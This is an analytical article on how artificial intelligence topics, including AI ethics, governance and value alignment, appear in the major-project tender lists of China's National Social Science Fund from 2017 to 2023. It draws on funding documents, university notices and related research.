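# AI topics in the major-project tender lists of China's National Social Science Fund, 2017 onward

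## How topics reach the tender list and what a title can show

The National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) is the central state fund for research in philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences. The Communist Party's Central Committee set it up in 1986, and the central budget finances it. Each year the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences, which runs the fund, publishes a numbered list of several hundred research topics and invites scholars to bid for them. A winning team receives a major project (重大项目), the fund's most prestigious type of grant. Many of the topics concern Party theory, Chinese history or philosophy, and since at least 2017 a few have dealt with artificial intelligence.

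The lists are public and their wording is official, so they are an attractive source for learning which AI questions the Chinese state wants its social scientists to study. Their value as evidence of this depends on where the topics come from.

### The National Office and its grants

The National Office is a Party body as well as a research funder. The political scientist Heike Holbig (2014), in *Shifting Ideologics of Research Funding*, places it inside the Party's Central Propaganda Department. It reports to a leading group of senior officials, whose management rules, *国家社会科学基金管理办法 （2013年5月修订）* (2013), give the group the power to approve the plan of topics and the final say on every grant. The Party's propaganda chief chaired the group when MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, published *More Money for Marxism in China’s Social Science Research*, which has data up to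 2020. The fund's spending on grants rose from 1.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 2.6 billion in 2019, and in 2020 it supported 5,463 projects.

Only a few hundred of those were major projects. The annual project (年度项目) is the oldest and largest category of grant, but it pays less per project. In 2011 the average was 250,000 yuan for a "key" project and 150,000 for a general or youth project, according to an official introduction, *国家社科基金年度项目简介*. Major projects received 600,000 to 800,000 yuan at about that time.

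The more important difference for interpreting titles is who writes them. Applicants for annual projects write their own. In 2026 the National Office gave them only a list of broad research directions, and Sun Yat-sen University's research office, in *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目新变化解析及常见问题释疑* (2026), warned its staff against copying a direction as a title. Bidders for major projects normally take the title as it stands on the list, which Holbig describes as subscribing to the official wording.

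### From suggestion to award

Universities and research institutes, rather than officials, probably write many of the topics. Months before the tender, the National Office asks them for suggestions. Its January 2020 call, *关于征集2020年度国家社科基金重大项目选题的通知*, allowed each key university directly under the Education Ministry to submit 8 to 12 topics, and each institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and each key provincial research institution to submit 3 to 5. Every suggestion needed a rationale of about 3,000 characters and the backing of the institution's academic committee, and it could not repeat an earlier suggestion or a project that the state already funded.

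The search for topics extended to the schools within universities. Yangzhou University (2017) could propose at most three topics that year and collected candidates from its schools. In September 2020, before the next national call, its humanities and social sciences office asked every humanities school for at least one topic by the end of October, so that the university could choose the best in time (*关于启动2021年度人文社科类国家级重大项目选题预征集工作的通知*, 2020).

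In 2020 the National Office had experts review the suggestions anonymously and vote on them, then placed some on the tender list. Eight suggestions each from 43 universities would have been enough to fill all 342 places that year, and institutes and provincial universities could also submit, so the Office very likely had far more proposals than places. Whoever had proposed a successful topic had to accept open competition for it and give up any claim to own the idea. The call did not bar proposers from bidding, and they presumably had a head start because they had already written 3,000 characters on the subject.

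Holbig's interviews from 2012 to 2014 support this. Research agendas had once followed Party and government documents closely, but by then they were more often based on surveys of scholars at leading universities. The heads of the fund's expert panels organised these surveys, and the Office remained "the ultimate gatekeeper". However, the first five topics on the 2025 list, *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025), all concern the thought or career of Xi Jinping, and some of these may well have come from officials rather than scholars. The list does not give the origin of any topic.

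Bidding opens when the list is published. Under the National Office's 2025 call for bids, *2025年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告*, institutions submit the bids. In practice, these are universities, academies, Party schools, ministries or military research bodies. Each team is led by one "chief expert", who must hold a full professorship or equivalent rank, or a leading official post at bureau level or above. A chief expert can bid for only one topic and may not already be running another NSSFC project. Universities also screen bids themselves. In 2020, Yangzhou University's research office asked for drafts about two weeks before the final version and had experts review them, according to its notice *关于做好2020年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标工作的通知* (2020).

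Asterisks on the 2025 list mark directional topics (方向性选题), within which bidders may choose their own angle and title. One example is no. 2, on the ideas and experience of Xi Jinping's years in local government. For all other topics, the National Office allows at most small changes to the wording, and it rejects topics that bidders invent themselves. The title of an award made under a directional topic is therefore better evidence of the scholar's interests, and the title on the list is only a heading.

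The Office checks the bids for eligibility and sends them to experts, who recommend winners. In 2017 the leading group then approved the names, and the Office posted them for seven days so that others could object. These steps appear in that year's call, *2017年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告*, which the Office issued under its older name, the Planning Office. Projects have a mid-term check after two years. Under the 2025 terms, teams that have made good progress and still lack substantial funds can get more.

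The terms have shifted over the years:

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics on the list | 369 | 342 | 315 |
| Awards per topic, in principle | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 (directional topics excepted) |
| Usual grant, in yuan | 800,000 | 600,000–800,000 | 600,000–800,000 |
| Usual duration | about 5 years | about 5 years | 3–5 years |

The list has become shorter, but the number of winners may not have fallen, since two teams can now win the same topic. The number of topics is therefore a poor guide to the number of funded projects, and the gap between the two has probably widened since 2017.

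Two kinds of tender fall outside this yearly routine. The first is a special tender that the Office often issues after a Party congress or plenum, for projects that interpret the meeting. *关于做好研究阐释党的十九届五中全会精神国家社科基金重大项目招标工作的通知* (2020), a notice passed on by Yangzhou University's research office, announces one with 105 research directions. The second kind covers education, the arts and military studies, which have their own administrators. The arts list for 2026, for example, comes from the Ministry of Culture and Tourism.

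### Two ways of counting

A topic is AI-named if its title contains 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), so anyone can repeat the count by searching the lists for that term. One example is No. 24 on the 2025 list, on aesthetic problems in content produced by AI (人工智能生产内容中的美学问题研究).

An AI governance topic must pass that test, and its title must also concern the ethics, norms, risks, safety, law or governance of AI. The aesthetics topic fails this second test. The next entry, no. 25, passes both. Its title is 生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究, "research on the value alignment of generative AI". Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with chosen human values, though the title doesn't specify whose.

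The second rule takes judgement. No. 23 in the same year concerns the ethics of intellectual property at a time of technological change through AI. It counts because ethics and AI are both in the title, though the winning project could turn out to be mostly about copyright. The word 安全 (*anquan*) is also ambiguous, since it can mean "safety" or "security". No. 22 on the arts list, *2026年国家社科基金艺术学重大项目招标选题* (2026), pairs the ethical norms of generative AI in the arts with 文化安全 (cultural security). This term refers to protecting a culture from harmful influence and has little to do with whether a machine works safely. The topic is excluded from both counts because it is not on the main list.

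Both counts also miss relevant topics whose titles don't contain 人工智能. The 2017 list, *2017年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2017), includes one on ethical constraints in the use of big data (no. 29) and a philosophical one on the "intelligence revolution" (no. 36). No. 10 on the 2020 list, *2020年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2020), is about a big-data system to give early warning of shifts in young people's opinion online. Much of what people outside China would call AI governance could be listed under such terms, or under "algorithm" (算法) or "intelligent society" (智能社会). The count can also rise when the research has hardly changed, if scholars who once wrote "big data" now write "artificial intelligence".

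A title can also name AI when the research is in another field. Topic No. 35 in 2017 is a study of combinatory categorial grammar, a formal theory of how words combine into sentences, "for computer artificial intelligence". The research is in linguistics, and its results might be used in AI.

A project's title can omit its AI content. This can rarely be checked, but the 2026 guide from the fund's education branch, *2026年国家社会科学基金教育学重大项目选题指南*, has a note of intent under each title. Topic no. 4 is titled simply as a survey of how pupils and students are learning, but the work requested in its note includes an intelligent system that gives early warning of pupils at risk. A keyword search of the titles would miss it. The main list has no such notes, and some of its plain titles may cover similar work.

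### Official priorities, or scholars' guesses at them

One reason to treat the lists as a sign of what the state wants is that every stage has political conditions. The National Office asked for suggestions with a "correct political orientation", centred on the major plans of the Party and state and on what government departments need for their decisions. Bidders in 2025 had to serve the strategic needs of Party and country. Under the leading group's rules, reviewers judge a proposal's political direction alongside its originality, practical value and feasibility, and the Office cancels a project whose results have serious political problems. These conditions show that a listed topic is acceptable. They are weaker evidence that anyone in power considers it urgent, because many topics that officials merely tolerate also meet them.

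Changes in the lists over time provide better evidence. Holbig found that, in the calls from 2004 to 2013, Party theory made up about a third of the applied topics in 2006 and 2007, just before a Party congress. Among the topics in basic theory, its share was 13 per cent in 2011, 25 per cent in 2012, a congress year, and 3 per cent in 2013. She also found a broader turn towards national history and culture, which she linked to a Party decision of 2011. MacroPolo searched the titles of funded projects for leaders' names and slogans, much as one can search for "artificial intelligence". Titles with "Xi Jinping" or "New Era" peaked at about 8 per cent of all grants in 2018, after the congress in autumn 2017, and fell to 3.2 per cent by 2020. So politics does affect titles, at least where politics is their subject. Neither study looks at AI, a technical and commercial field that may not follow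 the Party calendar as closely.

For recent years, the National Office's own documents give more direct evidence of its priorities, without a scholar's proposal in between. The research directions for annual projects in 2026, *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目重点研究方向*, include "AI development and governance" and the ethics of science and technology. In July 2026 the Office's call for another type of grant, *2026年国家社会科学基金后期资助暨优秀博士学位论文出版、优秀学术著作再版项目申报公告*, which supports nearly finished books, again named AI development and governance among the major questions it would favour. However, AI is one item in long lists that also include rural revival, childbirth policy and many other topics.

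The procedure itself gives the strongest reason for doubt. If a philosopher in Nanjing proposes a topic and other professors vote for it, the title may reflect what interests philosophers. This objection seems right about the wording and much of the detail, but it is less convincing about the general direction of the topics. Scholars have good reason to want a major project, and those who want one know what the Office asks for. Holbig found that leading a project of the fund had become important for a professor's career, and she describes Chinese social scientists as walking a tightrope between their own research interests and their wish for influence. A scholar's proposal is therefore partly a guess at what the Office will favour. When the Office accepts many similar proposals year after year, they are some evidence of priorities, though a single odd title is very weak evidence.

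Money is a poor measure of priority here, because the state risks very little of it by adding an AI topic. If every topic on the 2017 list had been awarded 800,000 yuan, the list would have cost about 295 million yuan, and one AI topic would have accounted for less than a third of one per cent of that. Yang and Lin (2025), in *China's Research Funding for the Humanities and Social Sciences*, describe a funding system designed to align research with national priorities, but in which the humanities and social sciences lag behind the natural sciences and engineering.

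The tender list is only one of several funding channels. The Education Ministry (2025) ran a parallel tender of 50 topics at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan each. The fund's own annual projects, which a count of tender topics would miss, also cover AI governance. The 2025 awards at Zhejiang University (2025) include one project on the difficulty of explaining the output of AI used in courts and another on the law of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos.

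Technical work goes through other programmes. A draft guide to the state's "New Generation AI" research programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿* (2018), proposed research on new kinds of neural network and listed explainability, the ability to say why a system produced a given result, among the problems to solve. Beijing was therefore interested in such topics, even if none appeared on the social science lists of those years.

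## The 2017 to 2021 lists: philosophy, journalism, policing and the first norms for AI

From 2017 to 2021 the National Office put 1,781 topics out to tender. Fifteen of them name artificial intelligence, and five of those concern AI governance.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics on the list | 369 | 364 | 371 | 342 | 335 |
| AI-named topics | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
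| AI governance topics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Titles with "big data" (大数据) | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The numbers are so small that one more proposal in 2018 would have raised that year's AI count by half, so the wording of the titles is more informative than the totals. The last row gives a sense of scale. "Big data" was more common than "AI" in each of these years, although its use fell by more than half. Two of the 2019 titles contain both terms.

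### 2017: a list older than the AI plan

The only title on the 2017 list that names AI is no. 35, the study of a grammar formalism for use in AI. The next two titles are more philosophical. No. 36 is about the "intelligence revolution" and a future in which technology reaches deep into human life. No. 37 treats "soft computing", a group of methods that tolerate imprecise data, as a revolution in science and philosophy. Some later titles cover practical uses of data, such as predicting antisocial behaviour (no. 117) and modernising the courts (no. 128). People now discuss these two subjects as part of AI governance, but neither title mentions AI or any limits on its use.

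The dates partly explain why AI governance is missing. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The call for bids followed on 24 July, but scholars had probably proposed most of the topics before they could read the plan, since Yangzhou University had asked for its scholars' suggestions by 10 March. Officials could still have added an AI topic over the summer, but there is no sign that they did. The plan may have had more influence on the bids, which were due on 24 September.

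The scope of that spring's call for topics was also an obstacle. The call was mainly for basic theory, with a moderate number of places for subjects that combine the sciences and the humanities. A proposal on logic or the philosophy of technology would have fitted it much better than one on how to regulate AI.

AI spread more quickly in scholars' articles than in the tender lists. Wuhan University Library's *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* (2021) found that the number of Chinese articles on AI in the humanities and social sciences grew fast after the plan, with 6,188 in the country's main index of social science journals between 2017 and September 2021.

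### 2018: news ethics in the "AI era"

The 2018 call, *2018年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2018), came out on 9 July, almost a year after the plan, and again gave most of the places to basic theory. Its topic list, *2018年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2018), has only two topics that name AI. No. 286 covers both a collection of language data from people with mental disorders and language research for brain science and AI. No. 307, "news ethics and regulations in the AI era" (人工智能时代的新闻伦理与法规), is the first AI governance topic in these lists.

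This topic is about the ethics of journalism and mentions AI only to describe the period. Still, software was already writing simple news reports and choosing which stories each reader saw, and automated accounts were spreading messages on social media, so there was plenty to study. The preceding topic, no. 306, is on "guiding information values in the intelligent age" and may cover much of the same ground, though its title does not name AI.

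Lin Aijun, a professor at Jinan University in Guangzhou, won project no. 307. Zhang Bo (2019), writing for the university's School of Journalism and Communication, reported that Lin Aijun presented the project's design in March 2019 to outside experts in law, computer science, psychology, journalism and history. Lin Rupeng, the university's Party secretary and a journalism professor, advised on the unequal power to communicate in an age of AI, and on global communication and governance. This suggests that people at the meeting had something wider in mind than a code of conduct for reporters, though a senior colleague's advice is weak evidence of what the project went on to argue.

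The same school won a second project that year, on the history of the Party's propaganda work. According to Zhang Bo, these were two of only 16 journalism and communication projects among the 342 major projects of 2018. If all 342 came from the list, all but 22 of its 364 topics were funded.

A project's number on the tender list differs from its grant number. Nankai University's research office (2018) recorded three major projects that year, each worth 800,000 yuan. No. 120 on the list became grant 18ZDA163, and no. 363 became 18ZDA175. Readers looking for a project's publications have to search by title, which may also have changed by a word or two.

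### 2019: six AI titles, one of them on the police

The 2019 list, *2019年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2019), has the most AI-named topics of the five:

- no. 18, questions at the frontier of AI in Marxist philosophy
- no. 44, a philosophical reflection on AI and its logic in the context of big data
- no. 169, building the rule of law in policing in the context of big data and AI
- no. 343, the current use of AI in the Chinese news industry and where it is heading
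- no. 370, the moral cognition and emotions of Chinese people, studied through psychology, brain science and AI
- no. 371, how AI can promote the development of education

These have little in common beyond the term. The subject of no. 370 is probably human morality, with AI as a research tool or a field that contributes ideas. No. 371 is worded as if the benefit to education were already settled. A scholar could still raise the harms of AI in classrooms under that heading, but the title doesn't mention them.

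Only no. 169 (大数据、人工智能背景下的公安法治建设研究) is an AI governance topic. It concerns building the rule of law in policing (公安, literally "public security") in the context of big data and AI. It is hard to tell from the title whether the project would seek to restrain police use of tools such as facial recognition and predictive software or give that use firmer legal authority. No. 157 on the same list, on criminal investigation with big data and "reshaping the system for protecting human rights", is more clearly about individual rights, but its title doesn't mention AI.

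The keyword rule misses another relevant title in 2019, No. 345. It is on strategies for controlling the spread of information online "based on machine game-playing" (机器博弈), the branch of AI behind chess and Go programs. The title also contains 安全, which here almost certainly means security. The topic appears to be the use of AI to control information, and the title doesn't mention controlling AI itself.

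It is uncertain why the number tripled in 2019. One plausible reason is that scholars who turned to AI after July 2017 needed about a year to publish enough to make a credible proposal. The state was already interested in AI before 2019.

### 2020: ethical risks and major risks

The 2020 list has four topics with AI in their titles. No. 40, "research on preventing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence" (人工智能伦理风险防范研究), was the most explicit AI governance title up to that point. The others are no. 45, on a logic driven by new-generation AI; no. 60, on how new-generation AI affects China's "high-quality" economic development and how to respond; and no. 270, on machine reading of the Dongba script, a largely pictographic writing system of the Naxi people in south-west China.

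Nos. 45 and 60 use the phrase "new-generation artificial intelligence" (新一代人工智能), which comes from the title of the State Council's plan. None of the AI titles from 2017 to 2019 uses it, so the phrase reached the tender lists three years after the plan.

The lists can change much faster than that. The National Office asked for suggestions in January 2020, when the coronavirus epidemic was just becoming widely known. More than a dozen titles on the list that followed concern epidemics or public health emergencies, while the 2019 list had none. Scholars and officials could evidently turn a new concern into tender topics within one yearly round. By that standard, they treated AI as worth some study but not as an emergency.

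The Education Ministry also had an AI risk topic at about the same time. Its guide for 2020, *2020年度教育部哲学社会科学研究重大课题攻关项目招标课题指南*, which seems to date from July 2019, has 60 topics. The only one to mention AI is no. 26, on a system for preventing major risks in the development of AI (人工智能发展中的重大风险防范体系研究). It is broader than the fund's no. 40, because "major risks" could include mass unemployment, accidents, military use or even loss of control over the technology, whereas "ethical risks" points more towards values and responsibility.

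"Major risk" was also something of a stock phrase. The fund's 2019 list has topics on preventing and defusing major risks in capital markets (no. 60) and in frontier biotechnology (no. 110). The ministry's title shows that somebody had added AI to the accepted set of major risks, but it is poor evidence that officials had any particular catastrophe in mind. Still, two separate tenders covered AI risk within about a year, which makes it less likely that no. 40 reflected only one professor's interest.

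Research funded under such a title can be quite remote from policy. In *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents* (2025), Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, credits the grants for no. 40 (20ZDA040) and for the 2019 topic on the logic of AI (19ZDA041). The article is about whether AI agents could have a moral standing like that of humans. Tian compares the "intentionality" of machines, the capacity of their states to be about something, with that of bats. He concludes that AI agents lack subjecthood and so can't ultimately become more than the tools they began as.

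That conclusion has some bearing on responsibility, because if a machine is only a tool, people must take the blame for what it does. But an official who read "preventing ethical risks" on the list would probably have expected something more practical. The two grant numbers also suggest a fairly small circle of researchers. Nobody may lead two major projects at once, so someone other than Tian very likely led at least one of the projects with these numbers.

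### 2021: responsible AI and rules for minors

The 2021 list, *2021年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2021), has two topics with AI in their titles, and both concern governance. No. 55 is a philosophical study of "responsible artificial intelligence and its practice" (负责任的人工智能及其实践的哲学研究). No. 319 is a study of technical norms for AI aimed at minors (面向未成年人的人工智能技术规范研究).

"Technical norms" (技术规范) can mean engineering specifications, such as how a system must verify a user's age, or looser rules about what a product should and shouldn't do. The lists group topics by discipline, though without headings, and no. 319 comes last in the journalism and communication group, after topics on privacy in intelligent media and storytelling in virtual reality. So its proposer was probably thinking of the apps and media that children use, rather than uses such as medical AI for children.

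The phrase "responsible AI" had already appeared in an official document in June 2019, when a national expert committee on AI governance published principles subtitled "developing responsible AI". Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, cite the committee's demand that AI systems become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. The term was also common abroad by 2021, so the proposer may not have taken it from the committee, but using it would have made a proposal look current and politically safe.

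Zhang and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing list the grant for no. 55 (21&ZD063) first among their funding sources. Their article starts from value-sensitive design, the American scholar Batya Friedman's idea that engineers should build ethical values into a technology from the beginning. They complain that Chinese work on the subject had been mostly abstract, and set out to measure what the public cares about.

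In 2023 Zhang and colleagues collected 1,052 valid responses to an online questionnaire about nine values. Respondents rated each value on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were all between 3.48 and 3.79. The researchers then used a statistical model to test how well each value's rating predicted a person's general sensitivity to the ethics of AI. Transparency was the strongest predictor, followed by fair algorithms, protection of jobs and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. Human agency and emotional balance came next. The weakest of the seven significant predictors was value alignment, which they call "value choice" and define as making a system's goals, decisions and behaviour consistent with human moral standards and social values. Information security and environmental protection had no significant effect.

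This isn't a reliable guide to the Chinese public's order of priorities. Participants were recruited partly by convenience and partly through other participants. The model also measures predictive power rather than importance. If nearly everyone rates security about equally highly, for instance, the rating can't help distinguish sensitive people from indifferent ones. Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the government's data protection measures have worked, but the survey can't show that.

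Their practical argument, which is more interesting than the ranking, is that the state's top-down ethics reviews of technology should draw on surveys of what ordinary people worry about. They also point out that societies weigh privacy against public security differently, so engineers have no single set of values to build in. This is a difficulty for any project on responsible AI, and they leave it largely unresolved.

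The article is only one product of the project and also acknowledges two other grants. Its first author, Zhang Xueyi, was an associate professor. Associate professors are normally too junior to lead a major project, so Zhang was probably a member of the team rather than its head.

### Fewer titles, with AI as their subject

Between 2019 and 2021, the number of topics that named AI fell from six to two, while the number of those on governance rose from one to two. The apparent turn towards governance therefore comes mostly from the loss of the five other AI topics. Scholars were publishing a fast-growing number of articles on AI, so they had not obviously lost interest in it.

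One likely cause is that the broad topics were already taken. Suggestions could not repeat projects that the state already funded, and by 2020 there were topics on AI and education, the news industry, the economy and Marxist philosophy. Topics without a winner sometimes return. A collection of writings on the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin appears under the same title in 2019 and 2020, as does a translation of the works of Yuri Lotman in 2020 and 2021. No AI title reappears like this, which suggests but doesn't prove that the AI topics found winners the first time. The rule against repeating funded projects can't have been very strict, however, since the fund's topic on ethical risks came so soon after the ministry's topic on major risks.

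Competition for places probably mattered as well. The Communist Party celebrated its centenary in 2021, and 21 titles on that year's list name the Party, up from 10 the year before, although the list was seven topics shorter. Interest in regulating technology had also spread beyond AI. Three of the 2021 titles are on governing internet platforms or the platform economy (nos. 79, 118 and 168), and others deal with the security of big data (no. 143) and the privacy risks of government data (no. 328). Some scholars who might have proposed an AI topic in 2019 may well have chosen platforms instead.

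The wording of the titles is better evidence of a turn towards governance. In 2018 AI is the name of an era in which journalists work, and in 2019 it is part of the background to policing. From 2020 onwards the titles are about AI itself, whether its ethical risks, making it responsible or setting technical norms for it. Counting only titles about the governance of AI itself gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 for the years 2017 to 2021. Three titles are very few, but all of them came after the principles of June 2019, so they fit the sequence of official documents better than the looser count does.

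Of the five AI governance topics, two are in philosophy, two in journalism and communication, and one in law. None of the fifteen topics with AI in their titles is in the political science or international relations groups, even though no. 144 on the 2021 list concerns technological competition between China and the United States and its consequences for China's national security.

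## The 2022 and 2023 lists: social effects, industry and national power

The National Office put 343 topics out to tender in 2022 and 317 in 2023. Four titles on the 2022 list, *2022年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2022), mention AI, and one of them concerns governance. Seven titles on the 2023 list, *2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2023), mention AI, and two concern governance.

| Year | No. | Topic | AI governance topic |
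|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 121 | The social impact of commercial uses of AI, and a system of governance | Yes |
| 2022 | 176 | AI development and new changes in social strata | No |
| 2022 | 324 | "Precise" international communication based on AI | No |
| 2022 | 332 | Rebuilding information services with human-centred AI | No |
| 2023 | 70 | The labour theory of value in the context of AI | No |
| 2023 | 71 | AI's impact on the upgrading of manufacturing, and a system of governance | Yes |
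| 2023 | 105 | Human intelligence and new-generation AI as joint drivers of innovation in management | No |
| 2023 | 177 | A home-grown Chinese theory of algorithmic communication in the context of AI | No |
| 2023 | 185 | The social impact of disruptive uses of AI, and information governance | Yes |
| 2023 | 313 | The combined effect of AI development on the national power of key countries | No |
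| 2023 | 314 | Great-power competition over cross-border data in the AI era, and China's response | No |

Seven AI topics is the highest number up to that point, although the list is 54 topics shorter than the 2019 list, which had six. AI had also overtaken "big data", which appears in only two titles in 2022 and one in 2023. "Digital" (数字) was more common than either, appearing in 15 titles in 2022 and 21 in 2023, on subjects from digital trade to digital government.

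Some of the rise in AI topics in 2023 may be a change of vocabulary, since scholars could sometimes use "AI" and "digital economy" interchangeably. In April 2023 the National Office published a guide for the fund's smaller annual projects, *国家社会科学基金项目2023年度课题指南* (2023), which included a topic on Marx's labour theory of value under the "digital economy". Six months later, the tender list included a topic on the same theory "in the context of AI".

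### Social effects and their governance

The three governance titles each pair the impact of AI with some form of 治理 (*zhili*), the usual word for governance, which covers steering and promoting something as well as restraining it. Unlike the governance titles of 2020 and 2021, none mentions ethics, norms, risk, safety or responsibility. A bidder in 2022 or 2023 could still write about ethics, but the wording points more towards measuring AI's effects on society and industry and then advising the state on how to manage them.

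No. 121 in 2022 (人工智能商业化应用的社会影响与治理体系研究) is listed among topics in applied economics and management, near one on the healthy development of the platform economy (no. 117). Its proposer was probably thinking of companies that sell AI products. The word "commercial" in the title seems to exclude AI that police forces, courts and ministries use themselves. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 list includes a follow-up to the 2019 police topic.

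No. 71 in 2023 is the weakest of the three as evidence of interest in regulating AI. It counts as an AI governance topic because its title mentions a "system of governance", but that could equally mean a set of rules for AI in factories or a set of policies to help manufacturers adopt AI.

No. 185 (人工智能颠覆性应用的社会影响与信息治理研究) went to Cha Xianjin of the School of Information Management at Wuhan University, according to Wuhan University's *Our University Approved for 9 National Social Science Fund Major Bidding Projects*. The school won five of the ten topics numbered 182 to 191, which appear to make up the library and information science group. Its other awards included one on competition between countries in science and technology security and one on intelligence support for decisions in a "resilient society".

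The winner's discipline gives some idea of what "information governance" means here. Information scientists study how people find, judge and share information, and how institutions organise it, so the project is more likely to deal with false or unreliable content and people's responses to it than with testing AI systems before release. This is only an inference from the winner's department and the project's title, and "disruptive uses" could cover almost anything.

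Two other 2022 titles are close to these but do not count as governance. No. 176, in sociology, is about who rises and falls in society as AI develops. Researchers would presumably look at jobs and incomes, and might recommend policy, but the title only describes change. No. 332 has "human-centred AI" (人本人工智能) in its title, a term that often signals an ethical commitment to serving people's needs and keeping them in control. This project is about redesigning information services, so the ethical idea serves as a design principle.

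### Marx's theory of value and the management of firms

No. 70 in 2023 concerns a problem in Marxist economics that AI makes harder. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while a machine merely transfers its own value to its products. If AI replaces most of a factory's workers and the factory still makes large profits, a Marxist has to explain where the profits come from. The labour may have moved to programmers and people who supply data, or the firm may be capturing value that workers created elsewhere in the economy. Alternatively, the theory may need revising, which would be delicate because Marx's account of exploitation depends on it and the Party still teaches it.

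An economist outside the Marxist tradition would probably treat this as a question about wages, ownership and market power. The answer also matters in practice in China, because it affects how one justifies the division of income between workers, the owners of AI systems and the state. But the title is better evidence that Marxist theorists wanted to keep their subject current than that officials had a policy in mind.

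No. 105 is more favorable to the technology. In its wording, human and artificial intelligence are jointly "driving" innovation in management, so the benefit is part of the premise, much as it was in the 2019 topic on AI and education. It also still uses the phrase "new-generation AI", six years after the State Council's plan.

### A tool of communication, and something to guide

"International communication" (国际传播) is the official term for China's efforts to explain itself to foreign audiences, which critics would call propaganda. In May 2021 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that these efforts should use "precise" methods suited to different regions, countries and groups. No. 324 in 2022 (基于人工智能的精准国际传播研究) is for research on "precise international communication" based on AI. It probably concerns using AI to work out what a particular foreign audience responds to and to produce or select messages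 for it.

The preceding entry, no. 323, is on how to guide "algorithmic culture" while building a "new form of human civilisation", another of Xi's phrases from 2021. It doesn't name AI, but it seems to be about how recommendation algorithms shape what people watch and believe, and the need to steer that influence. Together, the two entries treat AI both as something to guide when it influences the Chinese public and as a tool worth developing to influence foreigners.

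The April 2023 guide has the same combination. Its journalism section includes topics on the ethics of AI news and the effect of recommendation algorithms on young people's values. Another topic is the use and influence of social bots (automated accounts that pass for, or act alongside, human users) in building China's international communication system. The wording allows a critical study of other countries' bots, but "use" in building China's own system suggests that at least some of the work would be about deploying bots. The guide's management section includes AI's effect on how well the government regulates, and ways to improve it.

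The pairing is less stark on the 2023 tender list. No. 176 is about the challenge "intelligent media" pose to truthful news and how to govern it, and does not name AI. No. 177 is a call for theory that aims at a home-grown Chinese system. This aim matches the general instructions in the call for bids, *2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2023), where the National Office asked scholars to build an "autonomous" Chinese body of knowledge. Several other titles on the list have the same aim for other fields, including economics (no. 101), so AI may be incidental to no. 177.

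### AI in the rivalry between states

The 2022 list, like those before it, has no AI title in international relations. No. 169, however, concerns how events around the Bay of Bengal could affect the security of a Chinese scheme to process data from the country's east in computing centres in its west. The 2023 list has two such AI titles, nos. 313 and 314, which follow a more general topic on how disruptive technology shapes relations between states (no. 312).

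No. 313 (人工智能发展对全球重点国家国力变化的综合影响研究) treats AI as a cause of changes in national power. The title probably refers to "comprehensive national power", a measure Chinese strategists often use to assess states, which combines economic, military, scientific and cultural strength. A project on this topic would have to estimate how much AI adds to each component and for which countries. The topic reappeared in 2024, so it is less likely to have been one scholar's passing interest.

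No. 314 is narrower and concerns data that crosses borders. AI firms train and run their systems on such data, and governments increasingly restrict where it may go. The title ends with "and China's response" (中国应对), which indicates that policy advice is expected. Nankai University's *Seven NKU Projects are Approved as Major Projects* (2024) describes an award from the same year, on supply chains under great-power competition, that shows what such a project can involve. Its leader, the economist Li Kunwang, planned to measure the risks, estimate the cost of "decoupling" in trade and simulate how well different policies would reduce the harm. A team on no. 314 could do much the same for data.

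In October 2022, a year before the list came out, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so foreign policy scholars would have had good reason to propose such topics. Neither title is about cooperation on AI risks or international rules for AI. The closest is no. 12, a critique of "digital imperialism" that also covers China's voice in international digital governance.

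Military AI is missing from both lists, but the fund did support work on it. Peking University's *Major Project of National Social Science Fund* (2023) records a grant on AI and military security, numbered 22VMG038. No title on the 2022 tender list matches it, and its number has a different format from those of ordinary tender awards, such as 21&ZD063, so the money probably came through another channel. The tender list may therefore be an especially incomplete record of what the fund pays for on sensitive subjects.

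### No generative AI in October 2023

No title on the 2023 list contains "generative" (生成式) or "large model" (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems like ChatGPT. The call for bids is dated 20 October 2023, almost eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which set rules for companies offering such systems to the public, came out in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

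Lack of interest among scholars can't be the reason. In *数字时代生成式人工智能影响及治理政策导向*, Chen Sheng, Liu Zijun and Zhang Nan (2024) analysed Reddit comments about ChatGPT and proposed ways to govern generative AI. The journal had received their article by 26 April 2023, half a year before the list.

The most likely explanation is the long gap between suggestions and tender, and there is some direct evidence that parts of this list were old. At least five of its titles, including those on the unity and division of Europe (no. 296) and on county and township governance (no. 112), match entries in the April guide word for word. That guide has nothing on ChatGPT or generative AI either, though it has a topic on the metaverse in digital archives and one on "unsupervised pre-training" in language processing, the technique behind systems like ChatGPT.

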